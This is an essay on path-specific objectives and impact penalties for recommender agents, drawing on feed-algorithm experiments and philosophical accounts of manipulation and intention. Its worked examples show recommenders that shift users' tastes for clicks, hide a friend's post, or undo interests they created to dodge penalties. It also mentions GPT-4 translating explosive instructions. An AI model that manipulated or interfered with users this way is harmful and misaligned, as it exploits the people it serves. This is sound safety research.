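*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* draws a parallel with computer systems, which are secure if they withstand malicious people and safe if they withstand ordinary use. Making users type "Delete my_repo" before a program erases their stored code improves safety, because hardly anyone types those words by accident. It does nothing for security, because anyone who wants to erase the code can type them. Requiring a secret password would improve both. Path-specific objectives are most useful for states that are safe but not secure, because these objectives remove the agent's reason to attack a state and leave only its ordinary behaviour.

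Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and independently under many different influences, and political preferences already withstand competing attempts to change them. But a recommender that always picks the most clickable posts may keep pushing preferences in the same direction, unlike competing or random influences.

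Showing that a state is unstable is easier than showing that it is stable, because one natural behaviour with bad results proves instability, while proving stability requires ruling out bad results from every natural behaviour an agent might show. Farquhar and colleagues concede that nothing manipulable can be stable under every possible behaviour, because an agent might take the harmful actions for some unrelated reason. They conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree.

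Testing for stability also requires someone to decide which changes are bad, which the method was meant to avoid. Researchers often get round this by measuring *affective polarization*, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards the other, because many people agree that it is harmful when it grows. They ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). To compare results from different scales, they also give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

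An experiment directly tests the stability of attitudes only if nobody chose the influence for its effect on them. Few experiments fully meet this condition.

### Turning a feed algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved users of both sites from the normal algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. A chronological feed doesn't optimize anything, so it has no incentive to change its users.

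The change had large effects on what people did and saw. They spent much less time on the platforms, and more of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change over three months in affective polarization, polarization on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) kept the algorithm but pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The experiment had 23,377 participants and also lasted three months. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. None of the eight attitude measures that the researchers had chosen in advance changed significantly. Seven of the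 eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the measures.

Nyhan and colleagues wanted to know whether this change would reduce polarization, so the experiment had a purpose connected with attitudes. But the rule they used demoted posts according to who had published them, regardless of their topic or persuasiveness.

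A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news site, this cut the proportion of political news by more than half. People knew less about the news as a result, but their polarization and other political attitudes didn't change significantly.

These results fit the puzzle-box picture, because large changes to people's feeds barely changed their attitudes. But Nyhan and colleagues found that political content made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and news 6.7%, so even a large change to the feed may have been a small change to all the politics a person encountered.

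The participants had also been using the platforms before the experiments began. If the algorithm had already changed their views, turning it off for a few months might not change them back. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, who worked on the experiments, says he thinks people may overstate how much social media increases polarization, but acknowledges that the results don't rule out that it did so in the past.

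### Turning one on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and of switching back. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between the two. The researchers paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, so some had to switch while others kept the feed they already had.

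The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed. Positive numbers on the three opinion measures mean a shift towards conservative or pro-Kremlin positions.

| Measure | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
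| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on engagement and all three opinion measures, but turning it off had no significant effect on any measure in the table. This was despite about 3,800 participants starting on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one. A researcher who had tested only turning it off, as the Meta experiments did, would have concluded that the algorithm had no effect on these opinions.

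Gauthier and colleagues think the difference arose partly because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Users who later left the algorithmic feed kept following the accounts they had found there, so they went on seeing similar posts.

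Personality may also explain the difference. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have responded differently because of the kind of people they were. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for something like a desire for control.

It is hard to say whether this influence was unmotivated. The algorithm favoured posts that people engaged with. An average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It might have favoured conservative posts only because they got more engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. That makes the owner's politics a less likely explanation,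 but they still warn that the effects depend on the owner's preferences.

The experiment shows that seven weeks of a commercial feed can shift political opinions, which weakens the case for assuming that those opinions are stable. But an algorithm that seeks engagement may benefit from changing its users, as the ordinary recommender does, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if designers removed that incentive.

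### Posts chosen for their effect

Other researchers have selected content because they expected it to change people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people. They had a language model look for political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without changes, they spent a week moving these posts down in some people's feeds and adding them to others'.

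People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Most participants (74.2%) noticed no effect on their experience of X.

The researchers picked the posts to test whether they polarize people, so this is mainly evidence that attitudes can be manipulated. But the half of the experiment that removed posts is also evidence about stability, because X, not the researchers, had put those posts in people's feeds, and the control group kept seeing them. Hostile political posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes began. If removing them made people two degrees warmer, then showing them had kept people colder, whatever X's reason for showing them.

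This is compatible with the lack of any effect on affective polarization in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, because switching between their two feeds didn't test what would happen if most of the hostile political posts disappeared. The feeds contained similar amounts of politics, 46.5% of posts in the chronological feed and 50.2% in the algorithmic one.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other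 side or support for partisan violence.

Four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization. The fifth, called Add News, inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings to make people better informed. It had no significant effect on their news knowledge, but it reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest reduction of the five. This is the closest result in these experiments to a side effect in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because the algorithm changed an attitude it was not built to change. The comparison isn't exact, since an earlier experiment with news had also reduced polarization and the judges who selected the algorithm were looking for social benefits. The side effect was also welcome, whereas stability concerns harmful side effects.

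### Help with writing

Software can also influence opinions by suggesting words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. It shifted the opinions those people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. The researchers got the same result with a second topic, and most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

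*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) also found, in two experiments with 2,582 people, that participants' attitudes moved towards those of a biased autocomplete assistant. Again, most participants were unaware of the bias.

In both cases the researchers built the slant in, so the experiments test security more than safety. But the participants responded to the suggested words without knowing the reason for them, so an assistant that had picked up the same slant by accident from its training text would presumably have had the same effect. A path-specific objective wouldn't remove such a slant, because the assistant already gains nothing from changing the user's opinion. How much this matters in practice depends on how strong and consistent the accidental slants of real assistants are, which experiments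 with deliberately biased ones can't show.

### Passing moods and lasting changes

Some of the effects may have faded quickly. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale when a survey appeared in their feed. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, and the researchers concluded that these effects were probably short-lived. But the survey in the feed asked how people felt at that moment, while the later one asked how often they had felt each emotion over the past week.

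The change in feelings towards the other party lasted at least until the day after the experiment ended, but the experiment doesn't show whether it lasted a month. Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes while the feeds were still altered, as did Stray and colleagues. The writing experiments surveyed people after the task, and in 2023 Jakesch's team was still investigating how long the effect lasted.

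The best evidence of a lasting change is the list of accounts that X users followed. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people had followed accounts that would make even a chronological feed show them about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it would show people who had never switched. But the lists could stay changed without much lasting change in the people. If they unfollowed those accounts, their opinions might drift back or might stay as they were. The experiment can't show which would happen, because nobody cleared the lists.

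### Opinions and tastes

Most of these experiments measured political opinions or feelings towards parties, whereas the recommender in the earlier examples changes tastes, such as how much someone enjoys gardening posts or angry ones. Evidence about opinions may not carry over to tastes, because even different kinds of political attitude respond differently: in the X experiment, views on current issues changed but partisanship did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

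A few measurements reflect tastes more closely. For example, following an activist's account suggests an interest in what the activist posts, although the user might have had that interest before discovering the account.

Nyhan and colleagues also measured how likely people were to react to the posts they saw. In the simulated news site, seeing more of a topic always increases interest in it. By that rule, people who saw fewer like-minded posts should have become less interested in them. Instead, they became more likely to click on, like, comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they did see, and less likely to react to posts from the other side, although they saw more of those. People's tastes may have resisted the change, or the like-minded posts that still appeared after the demotion may just have been the most interesting ones, and the additional posts from the other side duller than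 usual. Either way, the result doesn't support the simulation's rule.

### When a small effect matters

Most of the effects above are small, and whether that makes them harmless depends partly on whether they accumulate. Suppose a feed pushes someone's feelings by *m* degrees a week, and a share *r* of any existing shift survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks the total shift is

$$m\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

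With a weekly push of 0.2 degrees, a one-week experiment measures a shift of 0.2 degrees whatever the value of *r*. If half the shift fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.4 degrees. If only 2% fades, the total reaches about 4 degrees after six months and eventually approaches 10. A short experiment can therefore miss a 25-fold difference in the long-term effect.

The existing results weakly suggest that such shifts don't accumulate without limit. Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of about two degrees after one week. If the same shift were added every week, the total would exceed 30 degrees after four months. Stray and colleagues, whose last survey came about four months after their first treatments began, found a shift of 1.5 degrees and suspect that the effect had levelled off by then. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different algorithms, participants and measures.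 It also doesn't rule out slower changes, such as those that build up as people follow new accounts.

A very small effect can also matter if it reaches many people. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effects in the three Facebook experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations. Suppose opinions on some question follow a bell curve and a feed moved everyone's opinion by 0.03 standard deviations in the same direction. The share of people on one side of the old midpoint would rise from 50% to about 51.2%. Nyhan and colleagues report that 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020, so about 2.8 million of them would cross the midpoint. That could decide a close election.

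The Integrity Institute's analysis concludes that the Meta experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization, which has grown by 1.1 standard deviations nationwide. It adds that there are other reasons to doubt that social media has done so.

Experiments on individual users also don't measure what happens when everyone's feed changes together. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopts them, because less hostile users would share less hostile posts and creators would adapt to what the algorithm promotes. Harmful side effects could also spread from one user to another. Their experiment couldn't measure these effects because most people around each participant still had ordinary feeds.

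An average can also hide large effects on a few people. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.03, or that 1% of people moved by 3 and the rest did not change, which would be far worse for that 1%. Likewise, a feed that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right by the same amount would change everyone's politics but leave the average the same.

Nyhan and colleagues looked for vulnerable groups by comparing people by ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy and how much political or like-minded content they had seen before. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the shift on X came mainly from Republicans and independents, but their sample was too small to test this reliably. Neither team examined people who were lonely, in crisis or already drawn to an extremist movement as separate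 groups, and both experiments included only adults.

Testing for harm directly is also difficult, because researchers would have to expose people to influences that might hurt them. For this reason, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warn that the two may not have equal and opposite effects. More like-minded content could polarize people even though less of it did not reduce polarization.

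## Is an unintended change of preferences still manipulation?

Farquhar and colleagues interpret a path-specific agent as one that "does not intend to affect the delicate state". If manipulation requires an intention to change people's preferences, such an agent does not manipulate its users, however much their preferences shift. This conclusion depends on what counts as intention and on whether manipulation requires it.

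### Testing for intention

Farquhar and colleagues take their idea of intention from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines it for agents that maximize expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would have no reason to act if the effect were certain to happen anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

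Formally, let a be the agent's action and REF(a) a reference set of other actions to compare it with. The agent intends to affect the variables **O** if some set **O**′ that includes them satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{a}\,] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{a',\,\mathbf{O}'_{a}}\,],$$

and no smaller part of **O**′ does. On the right-hand side, the agent takes a different action a′, but the variables in **O**′ still have the values that a would have given them.

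When the outrage item earns 4 clicks now, the ordinary recommender gets 13 clicks in total from it and 10 from the plain item, so it shows the outrage item. If the user's tastes were going to shift anyway, the plain item would earn 5 clicks now and 9 later, or 14 in total, and the recommender would show that instead. It therefore shows the outrage item only because doing so shifts the user's tastes, so it intends the shift.

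When the outrage item earns 6 clicks now, the ordinary and path-specific recommenders both show it. The table shows what each would score with the plain item if some of the outrage item's effects were certain to happen anyway.

| Effects certain to happen anyway | Plain item, ordinary score | Plain item, path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| The shift in tastes | 14 | 10 |
| The 6 immediate clicks | 11 | 11 |
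| Both | 15 | 11 |
| *Score of the outrage item, for comparison* | *15* | *11* |

The path-specific recommender would value the plain item as much as the outrage item if the plain item were certain to get the same immediate clicks, so it intends only to get those clicks. The ordinary recommender would value the two equally only if the plain item were also certain to shift the user's tastes in the same way, so it intends both effects. The recommenders differ in what they intend even though they show the user the same item and cause the same shift in tastes.

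The minimality clause requires that no smaller set of effects be enough. Without it, the path-specific recommender would also count as intending the shift, because the plain item reaches 11 when the clicks and the shift are both certain. The clause excludes the shift because making the clicks certain is enough alone.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for sets of effects because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason to act. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people will eat, and he gains from each death. He would plant it even if either one were going to die anyway, so a test that considered each death separately would imply that he intended neither.

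### What the verdict depends on

The test uses the agent's own utility and beliefs. If a site's owner earns money from real clicks, the owner's utilities are the totals in the ordinary column, even if the software has a path-specific objective. If the owner promotes the outrage item because of those totals, the owner intends to shift the user's tastes, but the software doesn't.

Beliefs complicate the mace example, in which software picks a new player's opponent and has learned to predict purchases from what the player knows about maces. If the player were going to learn about maces anyway, the software would have no reason to pick the opponent who carries one. By this test, the software intends to teach the player about maces but not to make the player overrate the mace, even if overrating it is the real reason the player buys it.

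The verdict also depends on the reference set. Suppose an ordinary recommender has only two outrage items, which earn 4 and 3 clicks now and shift the user's tastes equally. The first earns 13 clicks in total and the second earns 12. The recommender shows the first only because of the extra immediate click, so it doesn't intend to shift the user's tastes. Such a recommender would therefore pass the test on a site that stocked only outrage items.

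Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what a person intends depends on which variables the modeler chooses. They use the trolley problem, in which a person can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. The person who pulls the lever doesn't intend that death, because it does nothing to save the five. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. Here the person at the lever intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, but intends the death as well if one variable covers both.

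The same problem arises if the outrage item gets its extra clicks by making the user angry, and the anger grows into a lasting taste for angry posts. If anger and taste are separate variables and the designers protect only taste, the recommender intends to anger the user but not to change their taste. Someone who thinks anger and taste are parts of one change will find this distinction artificial. If the designers agree, they can protect both, and clicks caused by anger will no longer count.

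*The Reasons that Agents Act* also proposes a way to test for intention without knowing an agent's utility. The tester makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes its behavior. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there.

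Testing a recommender would require simulated users whose tastes shift whatever they see. If the outrage item earned 4 clicks now, the ordinary recommender would switch to the plain item, which would reveal that it had intended the shift. If the outrage item earned 6, the recommender would keep showing it, because its total of 15 clicks would still exceed the plain item's 14. In that case, a tester who made only the shift certain would wrongly conclude that the recommender didn't intend it.

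The test can also indicate an intention where there probably is none. The language model GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user. A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was about.

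### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* separates four things that definitions of manipulation combine in different ways: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a system with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving in a highly manipulative way. The paper attributes intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. It adds that designers are still responsible for making such a system safe.

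The path-specific recommender has no incentive or intent to shift its users' tastes, but its influence may well be covert. Most people don't know how a recommender chooses posts, and most participants in the feed and writing experiments noticed nothing unusual. Covertness is hard to measure, though, because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

Harm is harder to judge. One definition in the paper counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. But a user who has acquired a taste for outrage may be glad to have it, even though they would have been appalled by it a month earlier, and the definition doesn't specify which of these judgments to use.

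The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. On their view, the path-specific recommender doesn't manipulate its users' tastes, because it doesn't influence them intentionally. The change in tastes may still be harmful, and the designers may have been negligent. The recommender does intend to get clicks, so it might still manipulate users into clicking if it covertly exploits a weakness such as a quick temper.

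Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, drop the requirement of intent. They define manipulation for language agents, which act only by producing text, and they doubt that anyone can reliably attribute intent to such systems. They call an agent's communication manipulative if the person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of these reasons:

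- The communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
- The person was under pressure, because the agent would impose a cost on them for refusing.

Kenton and colleagues judge the benefit by the agent's objective. They include this condition to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from error, which can happen for many reasons and may be impossible to eliminate.

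Under this definition, the outrage item is manipulative if it gets its sixth click by making the user too angry to think, because that click benefits the agent. The extra clicks that later follow from the shift in the user's tastes benefit the ordinary recommender but not the path-specific one. With a path-specific objective, the same shift therefore no longer counts as manipulation, although the click that came with it still may.

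The shift isn't an error in the usual sense either, because it happens every time the recommender shows the item, and the recommender shows the item because of its objective. Kenton and colleagues' distinction doesn't clearly cover these "incentivized side-effects", as Farquhar and colleagues call them, since they are as systematic as manipulation but the agent gains nothing from them.

### Carelessness about reasons

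The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that what makes influence manipulative is carelessness about reasons. On his account, one party manipulates another if it meets two conditions:

1. It aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. It disregards whether the method reveals to the other any reasons they have for doing so.

A car salesman who appeals to a customer's vanity is manipulating them if he would have said the same thing whether or not it showed them a good reason to buy the car. He needn't want to hurt the customer, or even think consciously about what he is doing.

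Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be covert. In one of his examples, a woman sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be covert, her knowing this would mean that she had not been manipulated. Klenk also worries that this view would put the burden on victims to notice what is happening, when it should fall on those who manipulate them.

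Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, applies the "indifference view" of manipulation to recommenders. On this view, whoever runs a recommender is using it manipulatively if it shows content because the content holds people's attention, and not because it reveals reasons about what to buy or believe.

Klenk means indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons, whereas a path-specific objective makes a recommender indifferent to its effect on users' tastes. An agent can have either kind of indifference without the other. For example, suppose designers reward a recommender for posts that help readers make informed decisions, and score it as if the readers' tastes stayed fixed. It would be indifferent to its effect on their tastes, but not to whether its influence reveals reasons.

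The recommender in the example aims to get clicks and chooses whichever item gets the most, whether or not the item gives the user a reason to click. It is therefore a manipulator by Klenk's definition, even if its objective is path-specific.

The label "manipulation" applies to the clicks, though, because the recommender aims at them. It doesn't aim to shift the user's tastes, and Klenk excludes purely accidental influence. But the shift isn't purely accidental, since it follows predictably from a method that the recommender chose carelessly. One could say that the shift is a side effect of manipulation rather than manipulation itself.

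On Klenk's account, a recommender that shows the plain item only because it gets more clicks is just as careless about reasons as one that shows the outrage item, even if the plain item happens to be useful. Klenk accepts this consequence, since on the reading he adopts, only the manipulator's motive matters, and influence that reveals good reasons by chance can still be manipulative. A designer therefore can't use the account to decide which of the two items is safer to show. The account does identify a fault in choosing posts by clicks alone, and a path-specific objective doesn't remove that fault.

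The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a similar position. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, she holds that a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it, but needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate. The path-specific recommender has an aim, but it may have no estimate of how its posts affect people. Whether it is reckless therefore depends on whether recklessness requires knowing about the risk one ignores.

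### Side effects that nobody weighs

Even if the recommender doesn't manipulate anyone's tastes, changing them may be wrong. The doctrine of double effect is a traditional moral rule for actions with both good and bad effects. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, such an action is permissible if the good effects outweigh the bad and the agent intends the good effects but doesn't intend the bad ones, either as an end or as a means.

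A path-specific objective can meet the condition about intention, since it removes the agent's reason to use people's preferences as a means. But it doesn't ensure that the good outweighs the bad, because the agent's score doesn't depend on how much people's preferences shift.

Some of the recommender's choices will still pass. If a gardening post gets the extra click and leaves the user slightly more interested in gardening, the good probably outweighs any harm. But this is luck, because the recommender would have chosen the post regardless of how the post changed the user. The person at the trolley lever can compare one death with five and leave the lever alone if the numbers are reversed, whereas nothing in the recommender's objective would stop it from choosing a post that did more harm than good.

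The designers could weigh the effects on the agent's behalf, but they chose a path-specific objective because they couldn't say which preferences were better. Without some ranking, they can't calculate whether a shift in tastes is worth a click. But they may not need to in extreme cases, because someone who can't rank political opinions can still judge that one click doesn't justify overturning a person's politics. The hard cases are moderate shifts that come with real benefits, as when a news service keeps people well informed but gradually makes them angrier.

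The doctrine usually concerns side effects that an agent foresees, and a path-specific agent may not foresee any. It needs an estimate of how preferences would develop under the baseline, but it doesn't have to predict how they will actually change to compute its score. Failing to foresee a side effect may be a poor excuse, though. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who is too lazy to read the warnings about a drug and gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. They argue that we should judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have believed if he had read them. Designers who could have measured their recommender's effect on people, but didn't, are in a similar position.

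Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness that doesn't depend on intention. Let δ be how much more likely the action a makes the bad outcome than an alternative a′ would (or 0 if it makes it no more likely), and let c be the cost of each action. The blameworthiness of a compared with a′ is

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N},$$

where a larger N gives less weight to cost. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest result counts.

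Suppose the outrage item is certain to shift the user's tastes and the plain item is certain not to, so δ is 1. If showing the plain item would lose only one click and N is 10, the blameworthiness is 0.9. Someone who thought lost clicks mattered much more might set N at 2, which would lower the blameworthiness to 0.5. The figure is the same for the ordinary and path-specific recommenders because it depends on what they could have done instead, not on why they acted.

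If the site carries only content that provokes outrage, δ is 0 for every choice the software makes, because no other choice would have avoided the shift in preferences. The blame then falls on whoever filled the catalogue. Similarly, when the objective leaves out people's real preferences, it makes more sense to blame the designers for that omission than the software for following its objective.

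### What turns on the label

If manipulation requires intention, designers who give a recommender a path-specific objective have stopped it from manipulating preferences, provided that it learned the right score. Any changes in preferences it still causes are side effects, like pollution from a factory, and the designers would naturally measure and limit them. If carelessness about reasons is enough for manipulation, the recommender is still manipulative, and the designers would have to change how it chooses posts, because protecting more variables would not help.

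Under a broad definition, manipulation isn't necessarily wrong. Klenk deliberately leaves moral judgement out of his definition, and he suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents steer a young child who can't yet follow their reasons. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may include jokes and stories that play on people's emotions. They would rather identify all such behaviour and then decide which of it to prevent. If a recommender is manipulative in this broad sense, that is a reason to investigate it but not enough reason to ban it. Under a narrower definition like that of Susser and colleagues, calling it manipulative is already close to an accusation of wrongdoing.

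The user's tastes change in the same way whichever definition of manipulation we use, so a separate term for what the user stands to lose may help. *Preference integrity* means that a system's actions have not distorted a person's preferences, whatever the system's motive. If the user's new taste for outrage is a distortion, the path-specific recommender violates preference integrity, even though it doesn't manipulate anyone on the intention-based view. Manipulation can also leave preferences intact, as when a system makes someone feel guilty enough to renew a subscription they still don't want.

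Whether a recommender intends to change people's tastes and whether it has damaged their preference integrity also require different evidence. An auditor can assess intent by examining the recommender's objective, what it has learned and how it responds when an outcome is certain. To assess damage, the auditor has to study the recommender's users and compare them with similar people who did not use it.

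## Would penalizing preference change work better?

A recommender that shows the outrage item for one extra click does so because the user's real tastes don't appear in its score. Designers could put them back in and charge the agent for changing them. An impact penalty subtracts from the score a weight times the distance between the user's actual preferences and a baseline:

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{U} - \lambda\, d(Z, \bar{Z}).$$

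Here Z stands for the actual preferences, Z̄ for the baseline, d for the measure of distance and λ for the penalty per unit of distance. The designers have to specify how far apart two sets of preferences are and how many clicks to deduct per unit of distance, but they don't have to specify which preferences are good.

When the outrage item earns 6 clicks now, its path-specific score is 11 and the plain item's is 10. If the shift that the outrage item causes counts as one unit, any penalty above 1 per unit makes the agent choose the plain item. An ordinary agent would need a much larger penalty, because it also counts the extra clicks that the shift brings later.

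| Outrage item's clicks now | Penalty needed on the ordinary score | Penalty needed on the path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 3 | none |
| 6 | above 5 | above 1 |
| 8 | above 7 | above 3 |

The ordinary agent always needs a penalty 4 larger than an agent trained on the path-specific score, because it gains 4 more clicks later from a user whose tastes have shifted. If it finds a way to earn 10 more clicks from such users instead of 4, a penalty that used to work will stop working. The path-specific score leaves out that later gain, so the penalty only has to outweigh the immediate clicks.

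### A friend's post

The penalty can also restore the instrumental control incentive that the path-specific objective removed. The agent's posts affect the user's preferences, and the penalty makes those preferences affect the score. By the graphical test, the agent can therefore have an incentive to control the preferences again, this time to hold them at the baseline.

Suppose a friend of the user writes a post that would shift the user's tastes by one unit. The recommender can let the post through or hide it. Hiding it loses 0.5 clicks, and the penalty is 2 per unit.

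| How the agent measures change | Loss if it shows the post | Loss if it hides the post | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the user's starting tastes | 2 | 0.5 | hides it |
| From how tastes would have moved without the agent | 0 | 2.5 | shows it |
| Not at all (the indifferent agent) | 0 | 0.5 | shows it |

When the baseline is the user's starting tastes, the agent hides the post to keep those tastes from changing. If they were certain to stay the same either way, it would show the post and avoid losing the 0.5 clicks. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it therefore intends to control the user's tastes, which the indifferent agent never does.

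Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help. With the starting tastes as the baseline, a penalty above 0.5 makes the agent hide the friend's post, but only a penalty above 1 stops it from showing the outrage item. Exempting the first unit of change doesn't help either, because the outrage item also shifts the user's tastes by one unit. The two shifts are the same size and differ only in their cause, so the designers need a baseline that separates the agent's influence from everyone else's.

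The second baseline does that, but the designers have to predict how the user would have changed without the agent. Suppose their model predicts that the friend's post would move the user by only 0.3 units, when it really moves them by 1. If the agent shows the post, the user ends up 0.7 units from the baseline and the agent loses 1.4. If it hides the post, the user ends up 0.3 units away and the agent loses 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it hides the post. The agent will do this whenever the model predicts a shift of less than 0.375.

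A path-specific objective can use the same faulty prediction. The agent will then misjudge what the user wants, perhaps badly, but it gains nothing by making the prediction come true. A penalty, however, gives the agent a reason to change the user to fit the designers' mistaken prediction.

### Sushi, vases and doors

Researchers studying side effects ran into these problems with physical objects before anyone applied penalties to preferences. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested penalties in small grid worlds. In one, an agent walks to a goal past a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the sushi.

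Two of the tested penalties measure how far the agent's options have changed since the start. Eating the sushi would permanently put some states of the world out of reach, so an agent with either penalty takes the plate off the belt before the customer can eat it. This is called *interference*, which means preventing changes that other people or natural processes would have caused. An agent that hides the friend's post is interfering in the same way.

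Comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing prevents interference here, but leads to *offsetting*. In another grid world, the belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. With several of the penalties, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

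A recommender could give a person a new interest and then remove it to limit the penalty. Suppose a gardening course earns 5 clicks more than anything else on the site and gives the user an interest in gardening, which moves their preferences one unit from where they would otherwise have been. The agent receives a penalty of 2 every week the interest lasts. If ten weeks remain and it leaves the interest alone, it receives a total penalty of 20. Showing a batch of dull gardening posts would lose 0.5 clicks but end the interest after the first week, leaving the agent with a net gain of 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5.

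The 2018 remedy was a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty applies once, when the agent causes the new interest, so the agent has no reason to undo it afterwards.

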